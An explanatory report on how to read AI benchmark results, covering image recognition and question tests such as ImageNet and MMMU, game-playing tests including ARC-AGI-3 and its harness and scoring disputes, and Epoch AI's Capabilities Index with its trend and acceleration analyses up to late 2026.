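ImageNet is one of the standard tests on which specialised systems still lead. Volkov and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on it with their corrected labels, and the model scored 77.6 percent, almost 14 points below EVA-02. They did not test later frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra.

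The comparison favours EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's own labelled photographs. GPT-5.4 does better on photographs whose old label is wrong, scoring 46.1 percent to EVA-02's 35.6 on those with one valid label. The specialised systems also rely heavily on the whole scene. When Volkov and colleagues cut out each object and showed it alone, EVA-02 fell from 91.4 to 58.0 percent, while Gemma 4, a general-purpose model from Google, fell from 75.4 to 59.7 percent and finished slightly ahead.

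Scores for general-purpose models also depend on how the tester turns a model's written answer into one of 1,000 categories. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods using the same model, LLaVA-OneVision, and the same photographs.

- It scored 43.4 percent when it had to choose from the full list and any answer not on the list counted as wrong.
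- It scored 52.7 when the researchers replaced each unlisted answer with the listed category closest in meaning.
- It scored 62.0 when it named the object freely and they matched its answer to a category afterwards.

A chart that mixed these methods could show a gain of almost 19 points with no change in the model.

### From labels to questions about images

Since 2023, most vision tests for general-purpose models have consisted of questions about pictures. The best known is MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding), which Xiang Yue and colleagues released in November 2023. It has about 11,500 questions from university exams and textbooks in 30 subjects. A typical item pairs a circuit diagram, a medical scan or a musical score with a question that a student of the subject should be able to answer.

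| Date | Model | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4V | 56.8% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 69.1% |
| September 2024 | o1 | 78.2% |
| April 2025 | o3 | 82.9% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 84.2% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 85.4% |

For the human baseline on MMMU, 90 final-year students answered questions in their own subjects, with textbooks but without the internet. The weakest group scored 76.2 percent, the middle group 82.6 percent and the strongest 88.6 percent. Depending on which group is used as the baseline, AI reached human level in September 2024, in April 2025, or had still not reached it by November 2025. Stanford HAI lists MMMU among the tests on which models have "reached or approached" the human benchmark.

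These scores come from a 900-question subset, so a score near 85 percent is uncertain by about 2.3 points either way. The difference between GPT-5's and GPT-5.1's scores is smaller than that. MMMU is now close to saturation, and OpenAI left it out of the results tables for GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, came out in September 2024. It removes questions that models could answer without the picture, raises the number of options from four to ten, and adds a version in which the question itself is part of the image. GPT-4o scored 69.1 percent on MMMU and 51.9 percent on MMMU-Pro. Removing the questions lowered its score by 4.4 points. The extra options lowered it by another 10.7, partly because guessing became less useful, and putting the question into the image lowered it by 4.3 more. The 51.9 percent figure is the average of the scores after the last two changes. Google's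 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 81.0 percent by November 2025, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.5 percent in February 2026.

Leaderboards for such tests can be badly out of date. Stanford HAI reports that the best model on Video-MMMU, which asks about educational videos, scored 66 percent, below the human baseline of 74.4 percent. But that model is small, with 8 billion parameters, and Google had already announced a score of 87.6 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't on the leaderboard.

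### Separating seeing from knowing

A model can sometimes answer a question about a picture without using the picture. For example, a question might name the subject of an oil painting and ask who painted it. If only one of the four painters listed worked in oils on that subject, general knowledge is enough to answer. The standard check is to rerun the test without the images and compare the score with the score expected from guessing.

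In the original MMMU experiments, always choosing the most common answer scored 26.8 percent. GPT-4 scored 34.9 percent with only the text, and GPT-4V scored 56.8 percent with both text and images. Of GPT-4V's 30-point lead over the most-common-answer baseline, about 8 points therefore came from the text and 22 from the images. This split is approximate because GPT-4 and GPT-4V were not quite the same model.

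In 2024, Lin Chen and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Pro scored 42.9 percent on MMMU without any of the images. Another model, SPHINX-X-MoE, scored 43.6 percent without images, far more than the language model it was built on. Training with pictures shouldn't make a model much better at answering questions whose pictures are missing, so its training data probably included some of the test questions.

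A text-only check also goes out of date. MMMU-Pro removed a question if at least three of four language models of the time could usually answer it without the image. Later models know more, and may be able to answer some of the remaining questions the same way. To attribute a rise on MMMU-Pro to better vision, a tester would have to run both the old model and the new one without images. Suppose the new model scores 80 percent with images, up from the old model's 52, and 35 percent without them, up from 20. The gap between the scores with and without images has grown from 32 to 45 points, and this 13-point increase is better evidence of improved vision than the 28-point rise in the score with images.

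Video-MMMU also compares a model's answers before and after it watches the lesson. Human experts scored 33.1 on this measure of learning, and GPT-4o, the best model listed, scored 15.6. About a third of the models did worse after watching.

Researchers can also alter a picture so that a model relying on prior knowledge gets the answer wrong. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues showed models pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as an Adidas-like logo with an extra stripe. The models counted correctly only about 17 percent of the time, usually giving the number for the familiar version. A text-only check would miss this failure because the models do use the picture, but mainly to recognise the subject.

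### Tests of basic perception

Some image tests require almost no knowledge. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) used drawings of simple shapes to test whether four leading models could tell if two circles overlapped, count how often two lines crossed, or identify which letter in a word was circled. The models averaged about 58 percent on tasks that the researchers expected people with normal sight to get right every time. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 78 percent, so "blind" was an exaggeration, but the errors were striking because these models could already answer university exam questions about diagrams.

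Results from 2026 on comparable skills are uneven. ClockBench tests whether models can read the time from pictures of analogue clocks. When it appeared in September 2025, the best model was right about 13 percent of the time. Stanford HAI's 2026 report puts the top model at 50.1 percent and people at 90.1 percent. The top score had almost quadrupled within months, but the best model still failed about half the time at something most children can do.

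Models have become better at finding small things on a screen. In ScreenSpot-Pro, a model sees a full screenshot of professional software and has to point to one button or icon, which on average covers less than a thousandth of the image. The best model scored 18.9 percent in early 2025. In OpenAI's 2026 results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7 percent, both without tools for enlarging part of the image. GPT-6 Astra missed about two thirds fewer targets than GPT-5.6 Sol.

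The largest jump was in reading printed music. OpenAI tested how accurately its models could transcribe sheet music for string quartets, on a scale where 1 is a perfect transcription. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84. Such a large jump within one model generation could come from a broad improvement in recognizing fine visual detail or from extra training on sheet music, and the announcement doesn't give enough information to tell which.

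### Matching the test to the claim

ImageNet scores are best used as evidence of progress from 2012 to 2018, when successive systems were scored on the same test and their gains held up on new photographs. They provide very little evidence about whether image recognition has improved or stalled since 2022. A forecaster who extended the recent flat stretch of scores would be extrapolating a limit set by the test's labels.

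MMMU and MMMU-Pro measure how well models answer exam questions that include pictures, a skill that matters for much office and technical work. Without a text-only score for each model, they can't show how much of the rise in scores comes from better vision. Each perception test isolates one visual skill, but a developer can train for that skill once the test is well known, so a model's success at reading screenshots is weak evidence that it can read clocks.

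Evidence that AI sees as well as people would have to include high scores on several perception tests that developers had not targeted, along with scores from people who took the same tests. OpenAI's tables give no human score for the screenshot or sheet music tests. ClockBench does include one, and people were 40 points ahead in early 2026.

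## How to read the game-playing results

A win at a game can be evidence of very different abilities. The system may have practised that one game millions of times, as modern chess engines have. It may instead be a general-purpose model that has read many guides to the game and records of play, or one that had never come across the game and had to work it out by playing. Reports that AI has "beaten" a game often don't make clear which of these happened.

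### Systems trained on a single game

DeepMind's AlphaZero trained separately for each game, starting with only the rules. Its neural network took in a position, picked out promising moves and estimated who would win. A search program used those moves to look further ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. The network then trained on the search's choices and the results of the games, and the improved network played the next batch. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the Stockfish engine of the day after about four hours. In a later match of 1,000 games, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

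AlphaZero's four hours of learning relied on thousands of Google's specialised chips playing in parallel. The full chess run took nine hours and 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. The result shows how strong a system can become with almost unlimited practice, but gives little evidence of how quickly it could learn a game from a few tries.

Even a strong Go program can have weaknesses that a person can exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a program built on KataGo in 14 of 15 games. He slowly surrounded a ring of the program's stones, a tactic that another AI had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. The program didn't react until it was too late, although human players easily see the danger.

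### General models at familiar games

General-purpose models learn chess from text, which includes millions of recorded games. In 2023, hobbyists estimated that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at a rating of about 1,750, the level of a decent club player, when the prompt looked like a published game record. In August 2025, Google DeepMind and the data science site Kaggle opened Game Arena, where models play each other, with a chess tournament for eight models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 four games to none in the final. The harness described each position in text, provided no chess engine, and allowed three retries after an illegal move before the model lost the game. Magnus Carlsen, commentating on the final, estimated o3's rating at roughly 1,200 and Grok 4's at 800.

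The figures of 1,750 in 2023 and 1,200 in 2025 don't establish a decline, because the first is an estimate from many games under a favourable prompt and the second is a grandmaster's impression of one match. The tournament gives only a ranking, which would stay the same if every entrant improved equally. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* avoids this problem by using a fixed set of 100 new positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. A model can't have memorised the answers, though it will still have learned a great deal about chess in training.

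The best-known public runs were of Pokémon games, which take a person a few dozen hours. Here the amount of help varied enormously.

| Model | Game | What the harness provided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Red | Screenshots, some data from the game's memory, notes, a tool for walking to a chosen spot | 3 of 8 badges in Anthropic's tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Blue | Screenshots, memory data, a map of explored areas, helper agents for routes and boulder puzzles | Finished in about 813 hours |
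| GPT-5, August 2025 | Red | Screenshots, memory data, a map, notes | Finished in 6,470 steps |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | FireRed | Screenshots only | Finished |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | FireRed | Screenshots only | Finished |

An independent developer had given Gemini a map and a helper for some of the hardest puzzles, so its success in May 2025 doesn't show that it was better than Claude at Pokémon. The comparison between GPT-5 and o3 is fairer because one developer ran both on the same game. o3 needed 18,184 steps, almost three times as many as GPT-5.

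The 2026 results are stronger evidence because the models saw only what a player sees. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions the GPT-5.6 Sol run, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* cites Anthropic's report of Fable 5's run. Even so, the models may have learned about the game in training, since the web has many Pokémon walkthroughs and FireRed is a remake of Red.

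Slay the Spire, a card game with random draws and encounters, is harder to play from a walkthrough. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page summarising that researcher's reports, frontier models could barely beat the game a few months before October 2026, but by October they won over 90 percent of games on the easiest setting and up to 20 percent on the hardest. GPT-5.6 Sol has also won a randomised daily challenge in the sequel, which came out after the model's training data ended. The sequel is closer to an unknown game, but much of what players have written about the original still applies to it.

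### How ARC-AGI-3 tests an unknown game

The most-cited tests of learning something new come from the ARC Prize Foundation, whose co-founder François Chollet published the first one in 2019. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet recalled, in a comment reproduced by Willison (2024), that scores on ARC-AGI-1 took four years to go from 0 percent with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7 percent in December 2024, and 87.5 percent with far more computing. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, ARC Prize put the best commercial model at 37.6 percent in December 2025, and its *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent in November 2026. Familiarity with the format may explain part of this rise. *ARC Prize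 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' usual colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough that random button-pressing sometimes solves it, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

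Anyone can play 25 of the games. Another 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games are sent to the developers' servers. A further 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the hidden games as considerably harder than the public ones, with little overlap in mechanics.

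Scores on the public games are weak evidence. The foundation released a program that gets 100 percent on them by replaying human solutions. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports 96.42 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash after it had read manuals that an agent running GPT-5.6 wrote about the same games. That result shows how much good instructions help, but the games were no longer new to the model.

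### The human baseline and the scoring rule

To set the baseline, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public and tested 414 candidate games on them in San Francisco. It paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people attempted each game, and a game could enter the benchmark if at least two of them finished it.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that "Humans score 100%" because each game can be solved by at least some people, but a typical person doesn't solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

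The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the baseline *h* is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that needs *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², with *h*/*a* capped at 1.15. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 percent. Each level is weighted by its number, so the third counts three times as much as the first. In a made-up game with five levels, a model might do as follows.

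| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not solved | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The total is 4.03 out of a possible 15, or about 27 percent, even though the model solved four of the five levels. If it had matched the human baseline on those four, it would have scored 67 percent without solving another level. The benchmark score is the average over all the games. A fairly modest gain in efficiency can therefore look like a large advance, and readers who mistake the score for the share of games solved will underrate weaker models.

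Only moves in the game count as actions. Reasoning between moves doesn't lower a model's score, however long it takes or however much computing it uses.

### From below 1 percent to 100

ARC Prize reported a score of 0.26 percent for frontier AI in its launch announcement and 0.50 percent for the best model in its paper a few weeks later. The table shows the main steps since then. "Standard" means ARC Prize's own minimal harness, which it uses for every developer's models.

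| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

The two September scores come from the same model on the same 55 semi-private games. The runs differed in how much the model could remember from one move to the next.

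When OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score in July, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. It also summarises the older parts of long conversations instead of deleting them, which developers call compaction. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. On the public games, the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the text it wrote to about a sixth.

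ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results at six levels of reasoning effort, which support this explanation. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every level. With the Standard harness, it scored from 17.5 percent on low effort to 62.7 percent on maximum. But it scored 35.2 percent with reasoning switched off, twice its score on low, possibly because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

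The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and Astra's results under it depend heavily on the notes it writes. ARC Prize found that these notes were unusually precise, with rules, coordinates and plans in a shorthand Astra had made up for the game. The Standard score therefore partly measures note-taking. The Provider Adapter score is better evidence of what a customer would get, because it uses the memory features the developer built for its model.

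### How much of the jump came from the harness?

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July and Astra scored 99.9 percent in September, a gain of 92 points. With the Standard harness for both models, the gain is 55 points. The other 37 points come from changing Astra's harness.

A like-for-like comparison with the Provider Adapter would need GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the semi-private games, but OpenAI published only its result on the public games. If the two settings helped as much on the semi-private games as on the public ones, where they nearly tripled the score, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 22 percent and the gain would be roughly 78 points. Either way, most of the jump came from the model.

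The same problem affects the whole series, because ARC Prize's results page doesn't label the harness. Its July scores match the Standard ones, while its 99.95 percent for GPT-6 can only be a Provider Adapter score. A trend line through the page's scores would mix the two harnesses and make the autumn rise look steeper than it was.

A common harness doesn't suit every model equally well. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether the official test used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's already had. Chollet answered that testers may not use a harness built for the benchmark, but may use general settings available to every customer if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

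There are good reasons to exclude harnesses built for the benchmark. Before launch, the foundation had researchers design harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the other games. With a Duke University harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The harness had supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game.

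Developers can also aim training at a benchmark. Claude Opus 5 made the first big jump in the series, and Anthropic developed it after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one unusual game could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Both accepted that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but they disagreed about how far the gain extends.

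By late 2026 the strongest models had saturated ARC-AGI-3, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scoring 99.09 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 97.72 percent. The benchmark still distinguishes between other models. In October, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.42 percent on ARC-AGI-3, where xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05 percent.

Astra also passed the human baseline in efficiency. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the human testers cost roughly $13 per attempt.

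### Learning one long game by repetition

A typical human attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted about seven minutes. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests slower learning over repeated plays of Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game. The player builds a deck of cards, explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. A model normally gets ten playthroughs and a place to keep notes, and only the better of the last two playthroughs counts toward its score.

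Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported the first results. Scores stayed flat over as many as 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives an expert completed. Newer models did better than older ones only because they started higher. A strategy guide by an experienced player added just 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

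GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one card that let it avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card, so this was legitimate play, but Epoch AI banned the card to test a wider range of skills. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, as it stood in December 2026, reports that frontier models now perform above the median human on average and occasionally match the best. The human figures come from 13 people, some of whom already knew the game, and the best completed all 21 objectives.

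A high score still doesn't prove that a model learned by playing, since it may have been good from the start. To check, Epoch AI also runs each model with only two playthroughs, both of which count toward the score, and subtracts that score from the usual one. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained 2 or 3. These gains are better evidence of learning than the scores, and they are much smaller than one might expect from the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores.

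The harness matters here too, and no single setting suits every model. When Epoch AI had older text summarised sooner, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. An outside audit in July concluded that the set-up probably understated what models could learn. Epoch AI largely agreed but kept most of the set-up because it wanted to know how well models manage their own notes.

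### Is a perfect score general intelligence?

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't call Astra an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. When it launched the benchmark, it said that saturating it would not prove AGI. Its main reason is that the games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed goal, even if the player has to discover it. In most real work, results are less predictable and people may disagree about what counts as success. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7 percent.

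The case that Astra comes close to AGI relies largely on ARC Prize's own earlier standards. In its paper, ARC Prize said a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching human efficiency on hidden games that were new to it, and Astra did so with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Chollet also wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI. AI took about five years to beat ARC-AGI-1, less than a year and a half to beat ARC-AGI-2, and under six months to beat ARC-AGI-3.

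Those lifetimes may also be shrinking because developers now start training for each ARC format as soon as it appears. Chollet's test also covers every kind of task, and reading an analogue clock was still easy for people and hard for AI in early 2026. But ARC Prize's plans for its next benchmarks suggest that such tasks are getting harder to find. The foundation is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI improving itself, and few of the people who solved its games could do either.

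## How to combine many benchmarks into one trend

MMLU distinguished between the leading models for about four years, Humanity's Last Exam for less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 for about six months. No single test covers the whole period since 2023, so a long trend has to combine several. Raw scores aren't comparable across tests because the tests differ in difficulty. A model that gets 45 percent on Humanity's Last Exam is far more capable than one that gets 75 percent on MMLU, and an average score would fall if testers replaced an easy test with a hard one, even if the models stayed the same.

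One solution is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale.

### The formula

The index assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

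expected score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. With a slope of 0.2, four models equally spaced in capability would score as follows.

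| Capability compared with difficulty | Expected score | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points below | 12% | |
| Equal | 50% | 38 |
| 10 points above | 88% | 38 |
| 20 points above | 98% | 10 |

Each model improves on the last by the same amount, but a chart of the scores would show a slowdown at the end because small gains in score near the top represent large gains in capability. On this benchmark, going from 98 to 99 percent takes about 3.5 points of capability, while going from 50 to 60 percent takes only 2.

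The formula also changes how two gains on MMLU compare, one from 75.2 to 86.4 percent and the other from 90.2 to 93.3 percent. In raw percentage points, the first gain is 3.6 times the second. Under the formula with a correction for guessing, it is 1.9 times the second. If faulty questions also limit a perfect model to about 95 percent, the two gains are almost equal.

Epoch AI adjusts benchmark scores for guessing and, where it knows the error rate, for errors in the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives the example of the first version of FrontierMath, in which 43 percent of the mathematics problems in the three easier tiers turned out to be faulty. A raw score of 50 percent on those tiers therefore counts as about 88 percent.

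Slopes vary widely between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that is equally difficult but has a slope of 0.08. To raise its score from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. At the best models' recent pace of 14 points a year, that takes less than a year on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but it saturates quickly.

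### How overlapping tests fix the scale

Researchers infer capability, difficulty and slope from the scores, since they can't observe them directly. This is possible because some models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks.

Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.2. Model X takes only the easy test, model Z takes only the hard one, and both score 50 percent. Those scores alone don't show which model is better. Model Y takes both tests and scores 88 percent on the easy one and 12 percent on the hard one. This puts Y 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's, so the tests are 20 points apart. Since a score of 50 percent means a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, Z must be 20 points more capable than X.

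In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the method needs many such links. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores, after the corrections, lie between 10 and 90 percent, where scores are most informative about capability.

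The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so if the index rises in a straight line over time, that pattern comes from the scores and the S-shaped formula.

Benchmark scores alone can't determine the scale's units. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by giving two models fixed values, as the Celsius scale once did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is set at 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. At launch, Epoch AI said in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it would try to keep these values as it added benchmarks. Zero has no special meaning on the scale, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15 percent more capability than 130.

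Every model except the two anchors, whose values Epoch AI fixed by definition, has a 90 percent credible interval. If the formula and its assumptions are right, there is a 90 percent chance that the model's true position relative to the anchors lies inside that interval. In the data for September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (interval 159.0 to 164.9). Fable 5 scored higher, but the order could easily be wrong. The intervals don't include uncertainty about the method, such as whether the formula suits every benchmark or whether developers trained their models for some of the tests.

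Scores can also change after a model's release, because each new result affects the whole calculation. In an analysis of models up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. A chart that combines scores from old and new reports can therefore show small changes that never happened.

### The acceleration of 2024

To check whether progress had changed pace, Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record on release between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines to their scores, and the fit was best when the lines met at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The date is quite uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. Even after a penalty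 for its extra complexity, the two-line model fit better than a single straight line in 80 to 90 percent of resampled data sets, depending on the penalty.

In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Record scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for non-reasoning models. Because the two lines don't have to meet, they can show a jump. In September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line started almost 5 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. The first analysis didn't allow for a jump, which may be why it dated the change several months before any reasoning model existed.

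Ho and colleagues had found the same April 2024 break with an earlier version of the data. Their rates convert to about 8 index points a year before the break and 16 after. They also tested their detection method on simulated data in which progress never changed pace, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible changes for further checks.

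One such check is to remove GPT-4 from the data. GPT-4 led the index for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a record, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points in February 2024. Without GPT-4, the trend line for non-reasoning models rises by 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4. Reasoning models still improve faster, but by about a third rather than a factor of two.

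The speedup in 2024 may have been a return to an earlier pace rather than a permanent doubling of speed. DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, scored 104, and GPT-4 scored 126 fifteen months later. That rate, about 17 points a year, is slightly faster than the pace after the break. Progress may have been rapid in 2022, almost stopped for a year after GPT-4, and then resumed. Both interpretations are plausible, because scores for such early models are too uncertain to decide between them (Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110).

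### Evidence from other measures

If AI in general sped up, other measures should show it too. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures, then checked how well each curve predicted results it had not yet seen. Three of the measures showed an acceleration:

- the ECI itself
- a combined index of mathematics tests
- the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time

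Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the results don't establish a precise rate.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. A single straight line fitted it best. On this test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers have not focused recent training on these conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a modest change of pace could have gone undetected.

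The three measures that agree are less independent than they look. The ECI now includes METR's time horizons and most of the mathematics tests from the combined index. All three also rely heavily on verifiable tasks in mathematics and programming, which developers can use for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for correct results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

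### Extending the line to November 2026

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about 15 months later, on 9 November 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 174. The table shows straight-line projections from GPT-5's score at each of the measured rates.

| Points per year | Where the rate comes from | Expected score on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Non-reasoning models | 157.5 |
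| 8.3 | Before the April 2024 break | 160.5 |
| 14 | Reasoning models | 167.6 |
| 15.5 | After the April 2024 break | 169.4 |

Both of the slower rates are much too low, whatever caused the change in 2024. Fable 5.2 also scored higher than the faster rates predict. Its score was about 6 points above what the 14-point rate predicts, which puts it more than five months ahead of that trend.

A line drawn from a single model depends on whether that model was typical. GPT-5 was typical, since it lies almost exactly on the line that Epoch AI fitted to 13 reasoning models released up to June 2026. That line reaches 168.0 on 12 November. Epoch AI's 90 percent prediction interval for a new record-holder on that date runs from 164.5 to 174.1, so a score of 174 is just inside it. The interval is wider than the uncertainty about the line itself because individual models scatter around the trend. Fable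 5.2 was an unusually strong release, but one such model isn't enough to show that the trend has become steeper.

### What the index contains

Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside rankings, and uses developers' own figures for the other 14, which are mostly older tests. Few of the benchmarks test translation, image recognition or games.

| Field | Tests in the index | Notable tests left out |
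|---|---|---|
| Translation | None | WMT |
| Image recognition | GeoBench, Visual Physics Comprehension Test | ImageNet, MMMU |
| Games | Chess Puzzles, EBR-bench, BALROG, Mystery Game Puzzles | ARC-AGI-3 |

A few other entries also involve images, including OSWorld, in which a model operates a computer, and the index includes the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But machine translation could improve greatly or stop improving without directly changing any model's score. The index also includes few specialised systems. A chess engine can't take four of these tests, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its field.

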